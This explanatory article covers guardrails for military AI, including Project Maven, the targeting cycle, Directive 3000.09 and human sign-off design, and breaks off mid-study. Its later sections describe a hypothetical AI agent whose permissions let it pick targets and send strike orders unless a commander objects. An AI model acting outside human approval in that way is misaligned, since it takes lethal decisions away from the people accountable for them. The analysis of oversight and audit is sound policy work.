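# Guardrails for military AI: human sign-off, access controls, monitoring and audit

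## What military AI does and what guardrails are for

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that an armed force uses for work that normally needs human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in drone video, drawing conclusions from many reports, predicting which parts will run short, or steering a weapon. The US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses much the same definition. Its officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

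Guardrails are the rules, technical limits and checks that keep military AI within the purposes and authority people have set for it. Examples include a mandatory signature before a strike, a login that opens only some functions, and a log that lets an investigator work out months later who approved what. Although guardrails cannot correct a bad order, they are meant to ensure that the people with authority to decide actually do so, on information they have had a chance to question, and that somebody else can check afterwards that they did.

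### What armed forces use AI for

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven, the best-known American military AI programme, in April 2017 with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to apply computer vision to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said that year in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that the software was meant to pick out 38 classes of object and let each analyst do two or perhaps three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

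Maven has since moved from finding objects to recommending targets. Google, the original technology partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir built what is now the Maven Smart System. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which draws on Palantir's own demonstrations, describes a platform that combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The platform draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another tool proposes a weapon for each target. Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* notes that Israeli analysts in 2024 relied on two similar systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate lists of targets.

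All of these are decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend and leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or types of target, that an operator has selected. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a study-group paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the example of loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike and may in future reorder their targets as conditions change. The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative set out to field swarms of autonomous drones. "Autonomous" is ambiguous in announcements like that one, because a drone that flies itself is an autonomous weapon in the strict sense only if it also chooses what to hit.

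General-purpose chat tools are available to many more staff. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives department staff access to commercial models for research, documents and the analysis of images and video. It first offered Google's Gemini and later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. A chatbot's summary of an intelligence report can end up in front of someone who is deciding on a strike, even though none of these uses looks like targeting. By then the summary, including any errors, will look as if staff wrote it.

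The newest category is the AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps with software tools, without approval of each step. GAO found agentic AI among the DoD projects it examined, along with automatic target recognition. A harmless example would be an agent that reads a fleet's maintenance records, works out which parts will run short and orders them, after which a person might look only at the result. If an agent handled surveillance tasking the same way, it would make several decisions that people used to make.

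### The targeting cycle, and where AI enters it

Most disputes over guardrails concern the targeting cycle, the military's process for finding a possible target, checking and approving it, carrying out the strike, and assessing the effects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the American version in six phases, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes the same process in plainer language. The phases overlap, and staffs repeat them as the situation changes.

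1. *Objectives and guidance.* The commander of the joint force sets priorities, lays down the criteria for identifying a target, and settles who may approve what.
2. *Target development.* Analysts study how the enemy's forces fit together and nominate targets. Intelligence agencies vet the evidence behind each one. The staff then validates it, which means asking whether the target still matters and whether an attack would comply with the law of war. Each candidate goes on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list, and the staff ranks the targets in a single order of priority. AI enters here, since object detection supplies candidates and Maven displays the no-strike zones.
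3. *Capabilities analysis.* Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the damage, including the harm to civilians. They have used quantitative models for this for years. What AI adds is the automatic pairing of target and weapon. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine the decision to authorise a strike that may hurt civilians must not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process", and the most sensitive cases go up to the defense secretary or the president.
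4. *Commander's decision.* The commander approves the ranked list, rejects it or amends it, and orders go out to the units. Palantir's position, as reported in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), is that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.
5. *Execution.* Units work through a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They must positively identify the object at the "fix" step, and before they fire they confirm that a planned target is still valid and still where they think it is. Image analysis speeds up the finding and fixing. An autonomous weapon would carry out the engagement as well.
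6. *Combat assessment.* The staff works out whether the strike had the intended effect and whether to strike again. This depends heavily on surveillance, so image analysis is useful here too.

The time available for checks depends on the kind of target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff knows about early enough to include in a plan. Dynamic targeting covers those identified too late for that, usually within the current 24 hours, so people have to do much of the checking during execution.

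The order of the phases matters for guardrail design because formal approval comes fourth, after software may already have shaped the second and third. A commander can sign a list on which the candidate targets, no-strike markings and proposed weapons all passed through one platform. These are formally separate checks, but they will fail together if they draw on the same faulty data.

Commanders want speed because some targets are fleeting and others, such as a missile launcher about to fire, endanger their troops while the staff deliberates. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed Maven at a Palantir event in March 2026 and said that the same work once "literally took hours". With about 20 people, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven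 Smart System*, quotes Stanley as crediting Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about one every four minutes. Mishra and colleagues expect that better and faster analysis could also protect civilians by reducing mistaken identifications. The figures so far cannot show whether it has done so, because they count output and Stanley did not say how many of the 13,000 were the right targets. They also come from officials and events with an interest in the system.

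### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate control of these systems usually ask what place the human has in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles unless the supervising officer switches it off. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene, as with a weapon that has lost its radio link and continues its mission.

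The distinction is useful, but it describes a single step, and people often apply it to a whole system. Palantir says Maven keeps a person in the loop for the strike. That may not be true in practice for detection, because nobody reviews each stretch of video in which the software found nothing. Having a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee careful approval, since someone who accepts every recommendation after a glance still counts. Partly for this reason, the US policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

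### What the law of armed conflict requires

Three duties under the law of armed conflict, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law, bear directly on targeting.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at the combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack means taking every feasible step to spare civilians before, during and after the strike.

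Khachatryan, an international lawyer, connects each duty to a way AI can go wrong. Biased or outdated training data can lead a model to classify a school as an ammunition depot, which is a failure of distinction. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, but a recommendation that arrives in seconds can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Precautions become a continuing task because the software may change after its legal review. He also insists that the duties stay with people, because an algorithm cannot form intent or stand trial.

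Much of the targeting cycle exists to fulfil these duties. Validation includes a legal check, the collateral damage estimate informs the commander's judgment on proportionality, and positive identification supports distinction. So when an armed force shortens the cycle, its people have less time to meet their legal obligations. That may be acceptable if the time saved comes from software taking over the searching and sorting, but it is much harder to defend if it comes from people spending less time weighing the decision.

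### US principles and the offices behind them

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In Mishra and colleagues' summary, *responsible* means that people take proper care in developing and using a system, and *equitable* means that they minimise unintended bias. *Traceable* means that staff have the training and understand the methods well enough to operate the system. A *reliable* system has defined uses, and is tested and monitored for those uses. A *governable* system can be switched off, and its developers have looked for unintended consequences in advance. Britain and India have published similar principles, but Mishra and colleagues expect governments to apply the shared terms quite differently.

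A second memo, in May 2021, set six "Responsible AI" tenets for carrying out the principles. They cover governance, troops' trust in the systems, the product and acquisition life cycle, validation of requirements, cooperation with partners, and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort. It is doubtful how binding any of this is. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's 2026 review, points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets rest on a memo and are "not a department instruction". The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also shifted, since Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 ties it to models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

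The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the Pentagon's work on military AI. It writes guidance, provides training and oversees policy on developing and deploying AI, while the military services and defence agencies handle implementation. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that oversight of Maven move to the CDAO and that Maven become a program of record, with stable long-term funding. The CDAO therefore promotes the adoption of AI, writes the guidance on responsible use and oversees the main targeting platform. Few of its staff work on the guidance. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports GAO's finding that three of ten authorised Responsible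 AI posts were filled. Representative Don Bacon, quoted in the same article, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

That arrangement makes the more independent offices important. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials in which the troops who will use a system try it under realistic conditions, and reports the results to the secretary and Congress. Hegseth halved its staff, according to SoylentNews, citing a March 2026 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

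GAO is independent of the Pentagon. It investigates, publishes its findings, makes recommendations and tracks whether the department follows them, but it cannot give orders. In an earlier case, GAO recommended that DoD set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. DoD partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024. As of September 2025, the recommendation was still open and GAO had heard nothing further.

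### Three families of guardrail

Human sign-off is the recorded approval of a specific action by a named person with authority to give it. It exists to prevent strikes that no accountable person has judged, especially those in which a machine's mistake leads directly to the use of a weapon. The most serious practical risk is that people approve actions without properly judging them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the agency that then ran Maven, said in March 2026 that the system can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If a cell of 20 people had to review them all, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation, and requiring a signature would not give them more time. Whitworth was describing capacity, and nobody has shown that a real cell works at that rate.

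Access control covers the rules and technical checks that determine who may use a system, with which data and for which actions. It guards against an untrained officer having access to the strike functions, a tool for foreign battlefields being used on people at home, or an AI agent having wider permissions than its task needs. This gets harder as a system gains users and uses. By the Pentagon's count, Maven went from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A single list of approved users is not enough for such a platform, which has to keep budget analysts' access separate from that of targeting cells.

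Monitoring and audit deal with failures that nobody notices at the time. Monitoring means continuously checking a system and its users while the system is in service. A model that recognised trucks well in one desert may do badly after the enemy changes its camouflage, yet the boxes it draws on the screen will look the same as before. In an audit, someone who did not run the system checks afterwards whether the rules were followed. Khachatryan wants tamper-resistant records of every input and decision so that investigators can reconstruct an error and trace it to the people responsible.

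The families of guardrails depend on each other. An auditor cannot judge an approval that left no record, and a record is weak evidence of who acted if six people share the login. Each family can build on tools that armed forces already use to govern technology. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) lists these tools, which include procurement rules, testing, doctrine, standard operating procedures, logbooks and after-action reviews. A principle such as "governable" constrains people only once it is written into one of these tools, as a contract term that a supplier has to meet or a step in a procedure that an operator has to follow.

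## Deciding which decisions a human must make

Anyone setting up guardrails for a military AI system must first settle which actions need a person's decision and how substantial that decision must be. The usual requirement to keep a human in the loop leaves both unclear. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop using the phrase, and he illustrates the problem with adaptive cruise control. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, since she steers and chose to switch the system on. If the process is keeping a safe distance from the car in front, the same driver is only on the loop. The Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" drones are similarly hard to classify, because a pilot in a crewed jet would direct them. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who gives only the initial order as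 out of the loop. The phrase also sets no minimum for how much a human in the loop must contribute.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 does not use the phrase. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced his text in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The revision added a flow chart for officials, the ethical principles of 2020 and a working group to advise on reviews, but the experts Breaking Defense consulted saw no major new limits in it. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists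 quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 definition refers only to an "operator", but the glossary now defines an operator as a person.

The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

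The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends heavily on the term "specific target group", which means a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. Descriptions of semi-autonomous weapons in which the operator only has to pick a type are therefore too loose. The operator must make the selection, but software may do nearly everything else: find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target.

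The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do. Under a literal reading, a munition whose software could pick its own targets might still count as semi-autonomous if nobody plans to use it that way. The directive partly addresses this by forbidding commanders to use such a weapon as an autonomous one, or modify it to be one, without specific approval, but this rule restricts commanders' conduct without removing the weapon's capability.

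Several things fall outside the directive altogether:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems"

The last item matters most for AI because most targeting software falls under it. The directive separately lists weapons that it covers but exempts from its senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences against incoming attacks.

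### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The directive's central requirement is that developers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define this phrase. The closest thing to an official definition is in a US government white paper of August 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the white paper treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Human judgment here means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

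The directive leaves much undecided. A commander could exercise all the judgment at launch, hours before the weapon finds a target, because the directive doesn't limit how much time may pass between the two. Nor does it set a minimum for the information the person must have or the time to consider it. And because the rule concerns design, a weapon can satisfy it by allowing judgment that a hurried operator never exercises. A second rule requires people to use these weapons with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, but it also relies on the word "appropriate".

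The requirements around the phrase are more concrete than the word "appropriate," which nobody can check on a test range. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. An engineer can test whether a munition aborts when it drifts outside its area. The weapon's interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The services must certify that operators are trained to use it.

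There is a decent case for leaving the required level of human involvement open. A ship facing a salvo of missiles has no time for separate approval of each interception, but a planned strike on a building in a city can wait, so any fixed level would be wrong for one of them. However, the Pentagon sets the level case by case and does not explain its choices, which leaves outsiders little basis for holding it accountable.

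### Whether the directive is still in force

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the Pentagon's AI memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, but it quotes no passage of the memo that does this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) is more cautious. It says the order that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models "implied that previous departmental restraints would be reassessed", which falls short of repealing them.

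Later events fit the cautious reading. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the defense secretary to "issue an update" to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. There would have been little to update if the January memo had already cancelled the directive. Later that month a Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV, described the human-judgment requirement as current policy. Whatever the memo was meant to signal, the directive remained in force, and Human Rights Watch's claim looks wrong as a description of the rules at the time.

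The 90 days ran out on about 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since then. An unpublished one may exist, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. Congress should know, because the secretary has to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. For everyone else, the 2023 text remains the best statement of US policy, though a replacement is due.

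The president's order does not require keeping the human-judgment standard. The new version must fit a policy of faster adoption, "respect the chain of command", and cover systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person can monitor and correct a system without approving anything beforehand.

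### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's revised doctrine on joint targeting contains something similar. The previous update was in September 2024, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg's reporters saw the new version, which is unclassified but unreleased. A new chapter on the future contrasts present-day "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions" with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

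The document also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and of the danger of relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders stay responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tool they use.

When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not strictly contradict the chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But the assurance is narrower than it sounds, because nobody has said which operational decisions are critical. No published rule requires that a human always be in the loop, either. The directive allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve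 them, and allows certain defensive ones without that approval.

Official statements about keeping a human in the loop have also changed. DiNapoli quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who said in 2021 of defences against small drones that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Three years later Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

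In practice, the doctrine's two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the operator is absent, confused or overloaded, no strike happens when a human has to start the action, but the strike goes ahead when AI starts it and a human only monitors. An armed force could switch from the first arrangement to the second, keep the same staff at the same screens, and still truthfully say that a human is involved.

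### Meaningful human control, and the British and NATO wording

Other governments have put the standard differently. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the American, British and NATO versions and calls them "siblings", because they rest on the same law of armed conflict and differ mainly in the procedures, training and records they imply. That is only partly right, since each version would rule out something the others allow.

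Campaign groups call for *meaningful human control*, and 42 states backed it in a joint statement to a United Nations expert group in September 2025. It has no single agreed wording, but on most readings it would rule out a weapon sent to hunt a type of vehicle over a wide area for hours, with nobody judging the particular targets. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials could approve such a weapon. Human Rights Watch gives the main reasons for the stricter standard. Autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants and cannot pick up the subtle clues that show what a person intends, and their opacity would make it hard to hold an operator or a developer responsible for what they do. I expect a sceptic would concede that the accountability argument is the stronger one, because better sensors would not fix that problem.

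The objection is that "meaningful" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate". A strict reading would ban missile defences that protect a ship's crew, and a loose one would add little to what the Pentagon already requires. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in effect, though in a disjointed way, and that it should openly adopt the standard for targeting. If he is right, the two camps disagree less than their diplomatic positions suggest.

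Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", set out in the November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's rules on AI. A related British policy paper refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", so Britain uses the language of both oversight and control. Taken literally, oversight requires someone who can see what the system is doing. A munition that nobody can reach after launch would then be harder to justify in Britain than in the United States, where the definition of an autonomous weapon includes unsupervised weapons. "Oversight" is a useful term because it applies to a database or a planning tool as well as to a missile. But people can oversee a process without judging anything in it, so an arrangement in which AI acts and a person monitors could well meet the standard.

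NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies agreed in October 2021 and revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The first requirement is almost word for word the Pentagon's ethical principle of 2020. The second would rule out a strike for which no particular person is responsible, for example because a whole cell approved a machine-made list under a shared login. The other phrases do not mention this case. Allies with different laws can all accept the requirement for clear responsibility, which is useful if they are going to fight together. But a force can also assign responsibility on paper to someone who had no real chance to change the outcome.

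A scenario in The Cove is a hard case for all four. An Australian commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's model, which reports a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Analysts the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits. The scenario raises the question of whether the commander is working to the partner's standard or Australia's. According to the article, Australians deployed with partners in practice follow whichever standard the partner built into the tool. A government that has not written down its own rule can end up adopting the partner's by using its software.

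### Software that only recommends

Most of this wording came from debates about weapons, and decision-support software is not obviously a weapon. The directive exempts systems that are not weapon systems, and its glossary refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". A platform that draws boxes around vehicles and ranks them does not fire anything, so its owners can reasonably treat it as exempt.

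Suppose the same object-detection model goes into two products. If it guides a munition, a Department of Defense directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, a legal review, a readable interface and certified operators. If it runs on an analyst's screen, the directive requires none of that. The model can mistake a farm truck for a rocket launcher in either product, and the people in the truck are in as much danger either way. Under the directive, the safeguard in the second case is that a person selects the target. That safeguard is weaker if the person simply accepts the top line of a ranked list, which automation bias makes more likely.

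When analysts use AI tools, staff still have to validate targets, the law of war still applies, and the Pentagon's ethical principles and Responsible AI tenets cover software of every kind. The tenets are weak protection, though. GAO questioned officials on ten AI weapons and tools, some of which identify targets automatically, and officials for four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, KJZZ reported. The ten are a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The June presidential order also called for a general policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, which might fill part of the gap, depending on its contents.

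The boldest of several proposals for closing the gap comes from *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS. It would count the whole AI-enabled chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, including the software that fuses the data and selects the targets. The directive's rules on testing, interfaces and training would then apply to the whole chain, which would be a real gain. But tools whose targets an operator has to select would still skip senior review, because they would count as semi-autonomous. Someone would also have to decide which parts of platforms such as Maven belong to the weapon system, since these platforms handle budgets and spare parts as well as targets.

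No one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. DiNapoli would extend meaningful human control to target development, where candidate targets first appear, which would cover the software without anyone having to call it a weapon. This approach depends on a test that busy staff could apply to a ranked list of those candidates.

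An article in The Cove instead proposes a matrix with three dimensions. The first is the phase of targeting, from surveillance to the assessment of effects. The second is tempo, which can be deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive. The third is the AI's role, which can be decision support, recommendation, or recommendation with execution. Australia's defence department would write a rule for each of the 45 combinations. An advantage of this approach is that it regulates what the AI does at a given moment, so the department wouldn't have to decide what counts as a weapon. But the article doesn't propose any of the 45 rules, and the hard disagreements would be over what those rules should be.

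The most workable fix is probably a narrower one, applying the directive's existing requirements for testing, interfaces and training to any software that nominates targets, whatever else the platform does. This would cover the farm truck in both products without a new definition of a weapon, but it would not specify how long a commander should look at each recommendation.

### Three systems under four standards

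Three invented but realistic systems show how far the wording gets anyone.

The first is a loitering munition that circles for up to two hours over an area ten kilometres square. Its operator can select one tank on the video feed as the target, or order the munition to attack any tank of a given model it finds in the area. The second is a target-recommendation tool that ranks vehicles in drone video and suggests a weapon for each. The third is an AI agent that reads intelligence reports, picks targets from an approved list, assigns armed drones to them and writes the order for a commander to approve.

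| Standard | Loitering munition | Target-recommendation tool | Strike-planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous, because of its second mode; needs senior approval | Outside the directive as a stand-alone tool | Outside the directive while a person must approve each order |
| Meaningful human control | First mode passes; second fails on strict readings, and on looser ones needs tight limits | In scope only if the standard extends to target development | Same, and the commander must be able to question the plan |
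| UK: appropriate human oversight | Passes if someone can supervise it in flight | In scope; someone must oversee what it produces | In scope; someone must oversee the steps as well as the final order |
| NATO: judgment, care and clear responsibility | Passes if a specific person answers for each launch | In scope; someone must answer for using its output | In scope; someone must answer for the plan |

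These are interpretations of the published text, and there are no official rulings to compare them with. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The munition would be semi-autonomous if it had only its first mode. The second mode makes it autonomous because a model of tank is a class of targets, not a specific group, and a weapon with both modes needs approval as an autonomous weapon. An abort button would not remove that requirement, because the exceptions for supervised weapons cover defence against attack, and this munition searches for targets.

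Classification is harder when an operator marks a particular column of tanks on a satellite image that is twenty minutes old. The column is a specific target group, so a munition sent to attack it is semi-autonomous. But by the time the munition arrives, the tanks may have driven off and other vehicles may have taken their place. For munitions that lock on after launch, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker detects only what the operator selected. Whether the munition still counts as semi-autonomous then depends on how old the image is and how long the flight takes. A unit that took this problem seriously would put an expiry time on every selection.

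If engineers connect the recommendation tool directly to a weapon's fire control, it arguably becomes part of a weapon system. That system is semi-autonomous as long as an operator still selects each target.

Whether the agent is part of an autonomous weapon system depends on its permissions. Suppose the drones carry out whatever orders they receive, and an administrator changes one setting so that the order goes to them automatically unless the commander objects within five minutes. The software now selects targets and the drones engage them without further action by an operator. Together, the agent, the network and the drones fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, although nobody has bought a new weapon or changed the agent's code. The April doctrine describes the same arrangement, in which AI initiates and a human monitors. Whoever connects such an agent should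 therefore write down beforehand which steps it may never take alone. At a minimum, these would be choosing a specific target, accepting the estimate of civilian harm, releasing the order, and extending the area or time in which the drones may attack.

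## Designing the human sign-off on a strike

Once a force has reserved a step for a person, it has to write a procedure that specifies who sees what, for how long, and what happens if that person says no. A signature alone proves little. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, discusses "nominal" human control, in which designers include a person mainly to satisfy policy and leave them too little time, understanding or power to change anything. That person can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system they could not control.

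Boardman and McNeish use six dimensions of control from NATO research. These are freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. All six are matters of degree. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, defines a person as exercising agency if they can understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do in its context, decide on suitable action in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used.

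By these criteria, a person approving a strike needs time, independent evidence, knowledge of the system's error rates, and freedom to refuse. They also need authority, which is on neither list and comes from the chain of command.

### Five conditions for a real approval

Authority is the easiest condition to write down. The operation's orders should state which post may approve which kind of target, and up to what level of expected civilian harm. The software sends each request to the person who holds that post, who responds under their own login. If the approver lacked authority, the records may show that a junior officer approved a strike whose estimated civilian harm required a general's approval.

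A unit can set a minimum review period by rehearsing with realistic files and measuring how long trained staff take to check one properly. The AutoPractices Project recommends limits on the overall speed of decision-making, and what it calls "tactical patience" during operations. Approval timestamps show when reviewers lack time. Uniform intervals between approvals are as strong a sign as approvals a few seconds apart, because a strike on an apartment building should take longer to review than one on a tank in open desert.

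The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The figure rests partly on a laboratory study of drivers. ARI reads the research as showing that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. It reasonably presents five seconds as necessary for judgment but not sufficient. The rule would be nearly useless for a planned strike, because nobody can read the first page of a target file in five seconds, and a hurried unit might treat the legal minimum as the normal allowance.

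Independent evidence means at least one source that did not pass through the tool, such as the original video without the software's boxes, or a recent report from someone who saw the place. The AutoPractices Project suggests that the interface display the data points that led the system to mark a target. That is useful, but it only shows the reviewer how the tool reached its result. If the tool linked a man to the wrong phone, a screen showing that phone's movements will still look convincing. A file lacks independent evidence when all its sources trace back to one feed, or when the reviewer's written reason repeats the tool's wording.

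An approver needs to know how often the tool has been wrong about this kind of target, in this terrain, and over how many cases. A confidence score on the screen doesn't provide that information. ARI gives the example of Project Maven, whose image recognition was trained mainly on data from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use when US staff applied it to Ukraine in 2022, and they had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. An error rate measured in the earlier operations would have misled anyone relying on it in Ukraine. The sign-off procedure can show the latest test result beside each recommendation, with its date and place, and flag conditions that the tests did not cover. Asking approvers how often the tool mistakes civilian trucks for military ones at night would show whether they know the relevant error rates. If they have no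 idea, they cannot judge how closely to examine a recommendation.

Reviewers' freedom to refuse a strike depends on the interface and, even more, on their commanders. Rejecting a target or asking for more information should take no more clicks and no more explanation than approving it, and silence should never count as consent. The AutoPractices Project recommends that interfaces offer several courses of action and warns against designs that nudge people towards one of them. If commanders praise a cell for the number of targets it clears, or pass a rejected target to other officers until somebody signs, reviewers will learn that they are expected to approve. The usual sign of this is a refusal rate near zero, but an excellent tool could produce the same rate, and only a separate check of the tool's output can show which is the cause.

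The toolkit is based on the informed opinions of 49 people from military, legal, technical and policy backgrounds, gathered through surveys, interviews and workshops. It did not test whether any of the practices reduces errors. The toolkit warns that senior commanders may believe they have more choice than they do, because earlier decisions about objectives, data and interfaces have already narrowed what reaches them.

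### Experiments on people checking machines

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. A sign-off has to guard against both. Most research on them comes from medicine and civil aviation, and the two most relevant military experiments use the same simple task.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft from a partly hidden picture. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was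 right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

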